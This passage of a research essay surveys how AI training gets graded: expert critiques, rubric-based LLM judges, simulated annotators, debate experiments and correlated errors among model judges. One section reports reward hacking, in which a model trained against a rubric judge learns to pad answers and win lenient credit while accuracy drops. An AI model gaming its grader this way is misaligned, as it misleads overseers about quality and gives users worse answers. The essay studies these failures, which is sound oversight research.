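This makes sense, because a score of 62 doesn't show why the story lost 38 points. Many explanations fit the data, including bad ones such as length or the presence of certain words. A critique that points to a clichéd ending rules most of them out. However, the grader trained on numbers produced a score directly, while the other wrote out its reasoning first, which may account for some of its advantage.

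Ye and Benton found that selecting which outputs to show the expert produced no better rubrics than choosing them at random. They tried outputs on which the weak grader's own scores varied most, and outputs on which it disagreed most with the expert. Two rubrics written from the same examples differed more than the averages for the different selection methods did, so random variation in the writing outweighed any benefit from selection. They tested selection only for prompting, where each rubric draws on about ten examples, and it might matter more for fine-tuning.

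### What the savings would mean for human experts

The "expert" in these experiments was a stronger Claude model, so nobody yet knows whether the savings hold with human experts. Opus wrote a long critique of every output without tiring and followed one fixed set of instructions. Ye and Benton call this a simplification. The weak grader in the plan-writing task was also a Claude model and may have started with much of the expert's taste, which could partly explain why it recovered 39% of the gap without any updates.

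The remaining work would also take a lot of expert time. A tenfold reduction from 100,000 critiques still leaves about 10,000. At the ten minutes per proposal that researchers spent in *TASTE*, these would take about 1,700 hours, and the plans are more than three times as long as those proposals. The prompting method needs about 3,000 expert samples, or 500 hours at the same rate, but in the alignment task it did no better than the weak grader.

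### Writing the criteria once

Experts can write a rubric listing what a good answer must contain and leave the grading to an LLM judge, a language model that checks each criterion. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest public collections of such rubrics. For it, 182 lawyers and finance professionals wrote 1,100 questions based on their own work and 19,356 criteria for grading the answers.

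Each question has 10 to 30 criteria, with weights from −10 to 10. A weight of 8 or more marks something the answer fails without, and a negative weight marks a fault, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. Each criterion should test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and include all the information needed to check it. A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, and an independent expert later endorsed 93.9% of the criteria.

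The usual score is:

score = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of the positive weights

To test possible judges, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models grade the same answers to 101 tasks. Cohen's kappa was 0.59 between the two experts and averaged 0.60 between the experts and o4-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, so they chose o4-mini as the judge. It then graded 20 models three times each, giving about 1.2 million verdicts, more than any team could have bought from lawyers.

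A judge that agrees with an expert as well as another expert does can still be wrong fairly often, since the experts themselves disagreed on many criteria. An average also doesn't show where the errors are. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) had three experts and three models judge 4,052 criteria for financial reports. On the 2,867 criteria where both panels were unanimous, their verdicts matched 98.7% of the time. The majority verdicts matched on 90.4% of the full set, which implies a match of only about 70% on the 1,185 criteria where at least one panel was split. An expert's time would help most on these, and disagreement among the models helps identify some of them.

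### Sending experts the contested cases

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used disagreement among models to improve the written instructions. Two experienced mathematics teachers with doctorates had spent six months on a codebook, a rubric for sorting items into categories. It defined 29 things a tutor might be doing in a remark. The teachers met weekly to label remarks from real tutoring sessions, argue about their differences and revise the definitions. Each estimated the total time at roughly 300 hours.

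The study went back to the first version of the codebook. Six models from different companies used it to label 6,595 new remarks, and a program measured how far they disagreed on each one:

D = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c) / log₂ 6

Here p(c) is the share of models that chose category c. D is 0 when all six agree, 0.39 when they split three against three, and 1 when each gives a different answer.

The experts then helped to revise the codebook in three ways. They edited a model's proposed changes, answered a model's questions about unclear rules, or labelled 60 contested remarks each and explained their choices, without seeing the models' answers. In the last two cases a model turned their input into new definitions. The six models used each version of the codebook to label 4,032 remarks for which the experts had already agreed on a label:

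| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First version | | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edit the model's changes | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Experts answer questions | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Experts label and explain | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | about 300 hours for the whole project | 57.8% |

The editing and question-answering rows show the best of several variants. Editing probably had so little effect because the model drafted its changes without knowing which side of a boundary the experts favoured. A plausible but wrong rule is easy to approve. When experts label the case first, the model can build the rule around their answer.

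The three hours did not replace the 300 hours, however, because the experts had finished the six-month project before they tried any of the shortcuts and already knew where the boundaries lay. They also did the labelling exercise last, after the other two had given them more practice at putting the rules into words. A fairer test would use experts who had seen only the first version.

The result also doesn't show that choosing contested cases helped. He and colleagues did not test randomly chosen remarks, and random choice worked just as well in Ye and Benton's experiments. The explanations may account for most of the improvement. I would still expect contested cases to work better than random ones here, because the models did worst on the categories they disagreed about. A team could easily check this by giving the experts some of each.

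### How an answer can meet the criteria and still be worse

The agreement figures for rubric judges come from answers whose writers had not been trained to score well with the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to do so on medical and science questions. One model judged the answers using a machine-written rubric for each question, and three stronger models then checked the judge's verdicts.

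With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score rose sharply while the scores given by three stronger models levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the judge had newly credited. On medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three stronger models rejected grew from 39% to 65%. GPT-4o-mini gave credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, only hinted at what it should have stated, or was on roughly the right topic. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

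But a better judge cannot make up for criteria the rubric leaves out. After the medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models compared the trained model's answers with the original's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the answers had become more complete (up 1.07) but less accurate (down 0.85), less relevant (down 1.10) and less concise (down 2.91), and overall quality had fallen by about one point.

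About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including things such as facts, disclaimers or a clear layout. Less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. In response, the model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Longer answers met more criteria but also contained more false claims.

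The size of the effect is uncertain. No doctors compared the answers, and the instructions for judging without a rubric favoured short, accurate answers over long ones with several mistakes. That preference seems right for medicine, but it widens the gap between those judgements and the rubric scores. The effect was also smaller on questions from HealthBench, where overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, which put 22.5% of the weight on avoiding faults, but the model had not trained on those rubrics, so this result does not show how well they would hold up if a model were trained on them.

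*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes another problem, which comes from the scoring formula. An answer can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for warning about a dangerous drug interaction and 4 points for each of five useful details. An answer with the warning and two details scores 18 out of 30. An answer with all five details but no warning scores 20, so training will favour it. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group.

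The same thing could easily happen with plans for alignment experiments. A rubric might give points for a control group, a named dataset, a sample size and a statistical test. A model can learn to include all four in every plan, even when the experiment would measure the wrong thing.

### Catching it early

Several methods make a rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some of the criteria at each training step, so the list varies between steps. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. The two can be useful together because they act at different stages.

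Checking for over-optimisation used up many of the expert grades in Ye and Benton's prompting experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted, the two probabilities move closer together. When they stop converging, the real gains have usually ended. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger models' scores. However, it only detects over-optimisation caused by the judge's mistakes. If the rubric is incomplete, the model can move steadily closer to it while its answers get worse.

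That requires someone to compare whole answers without the rubric, but it need not take much expert time. If experts preferred the original on 78.4% of medical questions, as the stronger models did, most of 20 randomly chosen comparisons would favour the original more than 99% of the time.

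## Simulated annotators: models in place of people

Many of the savings in the last two sections come from experiments, such as Ye and Benton's, that used no human experts. A simulated annotator, a model that takes a person's place, makes such experiments affordable. But the results apply to people only if the model behaves like them in the respects that matter, which depend on the role of the person it replaces.

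### Whose job the model takes

A model can stand in for three kinds of people:

- **A crowd worker, who supplies ordinary preferences.** Such experiments usually ask which training method works best with labels of this kind. The model has to reproduce the noise and habitual biases in people's labels as well as their average opinion, or training will look easier than it is.
- **A non-expert supervisor, who judges work beyond their own knowledge.** The experiment asks how much some form of help improves their judgement. The model has to lack what the person lacks, and the help has to change its answers in the same cases.
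- **An expert, who supplies the gold labels.** Here the labels have to be right, and imitating human weaknesses would only do harm. The errors that remain should not favour the system under test, which is a risk if the two models are related.

A model can suit one of these jobs and fail at another. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o applied precedent correctly and ignored sympathy, which has no legal bearing on the case. Students had done the same, but sympathy had influenced the judges. GPT-4o might therefore supply good gold labels on what the law requires, but it would be a poor predictor of how judges rule.

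Even a model that agrees well with people may score differently from them. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), some models agreed with human raters of debate speeches about as well as the raters agreed with one another, yet the strong models tended to give lower scores. This matters little if an experiment only ranks the speeches, but a lot if a speech has to reach a fixed score.

### AlpacaFarm: a simulated crowd that makes mistakes

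*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated a crowd of annotators so that researchers could compare training methods cheaply and then use the best ones with human labels. The simplest version used a single prompt asking GPT-4 which of two answers was better. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but was far too consistent.

They therefore created 13 simulated annotators by varying the underlying model, the format of the prompt, the examples in it and the number of comparisons per request. For training, they also flipped 25% of the labels at random. If the pool prefers answer A with probability p, the flips change that to:

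p′ = 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

A 90% preference becomes 70%, and an even split stays even. The labels still imply the same ranking of answers, but each one carries less information.

To see how realistic this was, Dubois and colleagues hired 16 crowd workers. For each kind of annotator, they measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others of the same kind:

| Annotator | Labels that differ from the majority |
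| --- | --- |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 10% |
| Pool of 13, no flips | 26% |
| People | 35% |
| Pool of 13, with flips | 43% |

The variation affected the training results. When the team trained on human labels or labels from the noisy pool, quality rose and then fell as the model over-optimised against its reward model. With the single GPT-4 prompt, quality did not fall, so a researcher who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that training could safely go on much longer. Yet the best single prompt matched the human majority 68% of the time, compared with 65% for the pool and 66% for another person.

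Human labels cost about $300 per thousand. Labels from the simulated pool cost $12 per thousand for evaluation, where the team did not add flips, and $6 for training. To test whether the cheaper labels led to the same conclusions, Dubois and colleagues trained and ranked models once with simulated labels and once with human ones. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. However, they included models the team had not trained, from GPT-4 down to the untuned LLaMA 7B, which differ so much that almost any judge could rank them. Without those models, the correlation was still 0.94.

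The human and simulated rankings differed in two places. Against a common opponent, a small model trained by reinforcement learning won 55.1% of human comparisons and ChatGPT won 52.9%. In the simulation, ChatGPT won 61.4% and the small model 46.8%. The simulation also reversed the order of two models that differed in how many examples of good answers they had trained on. Dubois and colleagues call neither mistake major. This seems fair for choosing between training methods, but the ChatGPT result is a reason not to use the simulated annotators to compare models from different developers.

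A realistic simulated crowd can also be a poor source of training labels. Before reinforcement learning, the small model won 44% of comparisons judged by people. Training on the noisy pool's labels left it at 43%, while the single GPT-4 prompt's labels raised it to 50% and human labels raised it to 55%. The more consistent single prompt is therefore better for training a good model, while the noisy pool is better for predicting how a method will behave with human labels.

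These experiments used only short, simple requests and a single 7-billion-parameter starting model. The method also assumes access to a model much stronger than the ones under study, which a laboratory training the strongest model does not have. Random flips would probably imitate experts like those in *TASTE* poorly, because those experts' disagreements often had reasons that a reward model could learn.

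### Can a model supply the expert's label?

Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, tested six models on finance, law and biomedicine. They took 200 items from each of five datasets in which experts had agreed on the labels, and gave the models the task's written guidelines. The table shows the best accuracy among four ordinary models that answered directly, and among two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering:

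| Task | Possible labels | Best ordinary model | Best reasoning model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relations between names in financial documents | 22 | 67.5% | 73.0% |
| Stance of a sentence on monetary policy | 3 | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Type of contract clause | 32 | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| Function of a passage in a legal decision | 7 | 47.0% | 46.5% |
| Role of a segment in a biomedical abstract | 5 | 79.5% | 84.5% |

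Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step lowered their average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points. On the two models that Tseng and colleagues tested further, having the model review and revise its own answer also lowered the average, while taking the majority answer from five attempts raised it by less than a point.

Tseng and colleagues found that the reasoning models were mostly not significantly better. Only two of their 20 comparisons reached significance, and chance alone would produce about one. But 200 items are too few to reliably detect a gain of three or four points, and the best reasoning model scored higher on four of the five datasets. The results are therefore about as consistent with a modest improvement as with no improvement.

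In another test, three models labelled each item, read one another's labels and reasons, and labelled it again, up to twice. Accuracy rose on all five datasets, and agreement became almost perfect, even on the passages from legal decisions, which every model had mostly got wrong on its own. Agreement between models that have seen each other's answers is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Many items that one of the three had labelled correctly at the start still ended up with the wrong label. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer, whether it was right or wrong, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more readily, but often to a wrong one.

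Tseng and colleagues conclude that models could not directly replace expert annotators. The models they tested are now old, and the prompts included no worked examples. The study also did not compare the models with a single expert working from the same guidelines. An expert would miss some of the agreed labels too, so these figures don't show how far 74% falls short of an expert. People may themselves do poorly on some tasks. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that neither people nor models labelled evaluative language consistently enough to train a classifier. Its guidelines did not say whether to count implied judgements, and none of its annotators were native English speakers, so better preparation might have helped.

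Newer models do much better when an expert has written down what to check. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), three models judged whether answers met 552 criteria, and each agreed with the expert on 93% to 95% of them. The answers met fewer than half of the criteria on reasoning and safety, so a grader that approved everything would have done badly. The paper still calls the models a "calibration mirror" and leaves the final verdict to experts. Without such criteria, models did poorly on *TASTE*, so they seem much closer to replacing experts at applying criteria than at choosing them.

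### Weak models as judges of a debate

In scalable oversight research, models often replace the non-expert supervisor. The main example is debate experiments, in which a model judges two debaters that know more than it does. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for the wrong answer half the time and the judge can question that model.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used both kinds of judge. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The judges chose between two answers, with these results:

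| Help for the judge | Model judge | Human judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The human half of the study was labour-intensive. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 annotators and kept 21 after a trial period. The annotators spent more than 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgements, an average of at least nine minutes each. The model judges favoured arguments for their position or length, so the team ran every debate twice with the order swapped and limited the number of words.

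Model judges ranked the three conditions in the same order as people did, but their results were a poor guide to the size of the differences. Debate beat consultancy by 22 points with model judges and by only 10 with people, mainly because people benefited much more than models did from questioning a consultant.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models as "stand-ins for human judges" and answer keys in place of experts. This let the Google DeepMind team cover nine tasks with 128 questions each, using about five million model calls.

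Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. When only the debaters could see the source text, debate also beat a harder baseline, the judge answering alone, except with Gemma 7B, the weakest judge. When the judge could see everything, the results were mixed. On text questions, GPT-3.5 gained a little and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear gain. Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the debater, did worse with a debate than alone.

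Kenton and colleagues suggest that the models were trained mostly to answer questions directly, with little training in judging arguments. If so, the weak results partly reflect that training, and there is little reason to expect the same results from people. The paper lists the absence of human judges among its limitations.

People and models may reach the same accuracy in different ways. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. Ordinary model judges reached 69.8%, but this does not show that they got the same claims right. Models instructed to imitate people of particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. They are better supervisors than the people, but the gap in accuracy also makes them worse simulations.

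### People and models judge the same debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) made the most direct recent comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, presented at NeurIPS. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements on each. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable.

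Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each pair, in three turns of at most 100 words. Before reading the debate, each judge said what they believed about a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, then picked one of the two statements and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. After reading it, they picked again. The study analysed 507 judgements by people, who each took part in only one session, and more than 75,000 by models.

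The main human result comes from 92 people. Before the debate, 38 of them (41.3%) had the right answer, and afterwards 53 (57.6%) did. The starting figure is below 50% because about half the participants held the false general belief, which made the false statement attractive. Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Of those who began wrong, 35% changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who began right, so the switching was not just random.

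Consultancy produced no such improvement. Accuracy among 80 other people went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

People still gave many wrong answers after debate. Those who began with the false general belief went from 20% correct to 44%. Overall accuracy was 57.6%, and 92 coin tosses would give at least that share of heads about 9% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, but much weaker evidence that it made them reliable enough to be used as labellers.

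Carro and colleagues tested the models in two ways. Some judges simply answered, using whatever they already knew. Others had instructions to hold the true or the false general belief, half of them each, so that they would start nearer to where people did. These are the accuracies before and after the debate:

| Judge | Using its own knowledge | With an assigned belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
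| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

*Statistically significant change.

None of these gains matches the 16 percentage points that people gained. The three small open models did worst. Without assigned beliefs, all three lost accuracy, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. But the paper's title overstates the result, since three of the ten changes in the table are significant and all three are improvements.

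### Did the models fail to learn, or did they already know?

A judge that starts at 85% cannot gain 16 points, so the share of initial errors that debate removed is a fairer measure. Debate cut people's errors by 28%, from 54 to 39, and GPT-5.2's by 37%, from 30 to 19. By this measure, GPT-5.2 benefited at least as much as people did, but Claude Sonnet 4's errors rose from 28 to 40.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the facts were probably in the models' training data. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, had hidden the story from their judges. Debate may help mainly when it supplies information that the judge lacks. Kenton and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since debate helped most when only the debaters could see the text.

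Assigned beliefs were meant to make the starting points equal, but they make the results harder to interpret. The instructions required a model to answer sincerely from its assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps the false belief may have found the argument weak, or it may simply be following the instruction to hold that belief, whereas a person who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed is under no such instruction. Among judges with a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% correct to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Such different reactions to the same prompt suggest that the results reflect how a model follows instructions as well as how it responds to evidence.

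A better test would use facts that neither human nor model judges could know beforehand, such as events after the models' training or documents that only the debaters can read. The experimenters would then not have to simulate ignorance in either kind of judge.

The number of judgements also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Models made some 75,000 judgements on 200 debates (each pair of statements appeared in two orders), an average of 375 per debate. This gives precise results for the ten topics studied but cannot show whether other topics would give similar results. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them. The questions were hard only because they concerned unfamiliar facts, so the results may not apply to judging a long proof or a plan for an experiment. The human judges were non-experts recruited online, so the study did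 not test whether a model can replace a specialist.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) shows that weak model judges can benefit from debate even when nothing is hidden from them. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a second copy agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. This was compared with consultancy, in which the solver defended its own answer. Debate raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and left it about the same for the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

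Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did less checking once a critic had responded. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they show how much a result can depend on the choice of judge, so it is risky to predict people's behaviour from any one model.

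### Three people or three copies

Carro and colleagues also tested groups by sorting 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The members of each group had not voted together or known about the grouping. With votes weighted by each person's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The same people gained about 13 points as individuals, so voting added to the benefit of the debate. Simple majority voting did nearly as well, at 62.5%.

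In a separate condition, small groups discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Discussion did not measurably improve members' accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, though their confidence went up.

No method significantly improved the accuracy of a group of models. With weighted voting, the accuracy of three judges went from 52.5% to 55.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Making the models reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In these discussions, models in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they did so somewhat more often when their own answer was right.

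However, the human groups contained three different people, while every model voting group used copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different assigned beliefs. Carro and colleagues did not test voting among different models, but they did test discussion in mixed groups of seven, drawn from five models and given varied personal descriptions. The accuracy of individual judges in these groups rose significantly, from 58.3% to 64.3%. In groups of the same size made up of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed groups differed in both their models and their descriptions, so the experiment does not show which of the two helped.

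## Copies of one annotator and the problem of shared errors

Once a team has found a model that labels well, it can run a thousand copies and label a thousand items in the time one copy takes to label one. This removes the shortage of labeling hours. The benefit of giving every copy the same item is less clear. Carro and colleagues saw no measurable benefit when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted on a debate. Simple arithmetic shows why that might happen.

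### What averaging removes

Suppose an annotator scores research plans out of 100 and makes two kinds of error. Random errors, which differ each time the annotator scores a plan, have a standard deviation of 8 points. The annotator also misjudges particular plans in the same way every time, perhaps by overrating a fashionable method, and these repeated errors have a standard deviation of 6 points across plans.

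If an annotator's slips are typically 8 points and their repeated misjudgements 6 points, the typical error of a single score is √(8² + 6²) = 10 points. Averaging the scores of 100 copies of that annotator reduces the slips to 0.8 points but not the repeated misjudgements, so the typical error is still √(0.8² + 6²) ≈ 6.05 points. With 100 equally good annotators with independent errors, it would be 1 point.

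The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let n annotators each have errors with variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two annotators' errors.

1. The variance of the sum of their errors is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². The second term comes from the errors that pairs of annotators share.
2. The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.
3. The average of m independent annotators would have a variance of σ² / m.
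4. The two variances are equal when:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This m is the effective number of annotators. In the example, ρ is 6² / 10² = 0.36, so the 100 copies are worth 2.7 independent annotators. However many copies the team adds, m never exceeds 1/ρ, which is about 2.8 here. The limit falls quickly as the correlation rises:

| Annotators | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
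| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Endless panel | 10 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

The formula does not capture shared errors that are the same on every item. If every annotator scores every plan 5 points too high, ρ does not change, because a correlation only reflects how errors vary from item to item. Averaging does not remove those 5 points.

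Some direct evidence on repeating one model comes from a company writing about its own product. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) describes how Squoosh had Gemini models predict the results of A/B tests, which show two versions of a web page to different visitors and record which does better. The results serve as gold labels that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Each model voted 16 times per test, and the 16 votes carried about as much information as two independent votes (1.9 to 2.6, depending on the model and prompt).

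That calculation uses the correlation between votes, not between errors, so a panel that was always right would also count as a single vote. But these panels were only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of about 0.2 against the real winners, so correct answers cannot explain most of the agreement. In a further trial, the panel was unanimous on 33 tests. An earlier run had also made predictions on 31 of these, and the two runs matched every time. The panel was right on only 25 of the 33, while always choosing the redesigned page would have been right on 31.

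### Nine judges, two votes

Using different models should lower ρ, and Kohli (2026) measured by how much in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer served as the gold label.

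The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 effective judges

An endless panel of such models would be worth 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Five judges already provided 1.96 on average.

All nine models in the panel were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, Qwen3-32B. A simulated panel with the same error rates but independent errors was right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best single model was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a team would need gold labels to know which model was best. The Dawid–Skene method, which assumes independent errors, did slightly worse than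 a simple majority vote on the main dataset.

Some of the 51 failures are debatable. People disagreed unusually often on 36 of them, and on average 35% of people chose the answer that counted as the panel's mistake. But ambiguity does not explain the whole result, because on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

Kohli also reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' output more random. The effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.17 with these changes, but asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. All nine models received the same change each time, so these results do not show what happens when members of a panel get different prompts. Dooskin combined two prompts in one panel and found no clear gain.

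By the same measure, ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent annotators, depending on the dataset. That comparison favours people, because their own majority defines the right answer. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading becomes the gold label, so it doesn't count as a shared error.

### Better models make more of the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, two models that were both wrong matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random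 picks.

Models from the same developer matched more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after allowing for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different developers. Similarly, the most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's results came from different developers (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60), while pairs from the same developer averaged about 0.44.

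This is a problem for a team that wants both accuracy and independence, but the measured link between accuracy and correlated errors may be partly an artefact. As with Humanity's Last Exam, wrong answer keys account for a larger share of a model's apparent mistakes as it improves. When the key is wrong, two good models that both give the true answer count as making the same error. Questions with one especially tempting wrong answer could have a similar effect. Still, current models are more accurate than the ones in either study, so it would be unwise to assume that their errors are less correlated.

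Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used some of the models as judges, with each judge's own answers serving as the answer key for the other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given, and the effect was often larger for models from its own developer. Each judge also underrated models more accurate than itself. If a laboratory uses its best model to check a slightly weaker one, the errors it is most likely to miss are the ones both models make.

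### Specialists share errors too

Experts can make the same mistakes without talking to one another. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu modelled how similar two judges' opinions will be, given the cues they use, the weight they give each cue and how consistent they are. They found that the correlation between the cues was central. One reviewer of research plans may look for clear writing and another for tidy statistics. If experienced researchers usually provide both, the two reviewers will tend to agree, and both may overrate a polished plan that measures the wrong thing.

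Dooskin gives another example from the company's own data. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B testing predicted the winners of 50 tests. The original page had won half of these tests. The practitioners agreed fairly well with one another, with an average kappa of 0.53, but were right only 48.5% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests. By the calculation used for the models' votes, the 15 practitioners were equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts.

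Squoosh benefits if human experts look weak, and 50 tests are too few to rule out a little skill. The task may also be nearly impossible, since two screenshots may not show enough to predict what customers will do. Even so, a team without the recorded outcomes could easily have taken a kappa of 0.53 as a sign of good labels, and a fuzzy task has no such outcomes to correct that impression.

### Imitating particular people

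If copies of a model agree too much, a team might try to make each copy answer as a different person. A persona prompt describes somebody, often just by age, sex and background, and instructs the model to respond as that person would. A digital twin also draws on a record of what the person has said, such as survey answers, an interview or published writing. A good twin of a busy specialist could label items while the specialist did something else.

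Persona prompts seem to produce too little variety. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2, now an old model, descriptions of the people who had labelled two datasets. For one dataset, six people had labelled tweets about Brexit for hate speech. Agreement among them, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.35, while agreement among the personas was between 0.58 and 0.81.

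The other dataset contained abusive messages to chatbots, labelled by eight gender studies experts. The experts scored 0.65 and the personas 0.60 to 0.91, depending on how random the output was. A single persona was the closest match for seven of the eight experts, while six of the other personas resembled none of them. The eight personas would therefore have been a poor substitute for the eight experts.

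Digital twins use much more information. The *Twin-2K-500* dataset has answers from more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and spending. To make a twin, researchers put a person's answers into a model's prompt, followed by a new question. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports that the twins were 72% accurate in the first tests, which is 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers.

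That sounds close to a copy, but the measure is generous. An answer of 6 where the person said 5 on a seven-point scale counts as 83% accurate. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies and compared their answers with those of their twins:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
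| --- | --- | --- |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Demographics only | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| All the person's past answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

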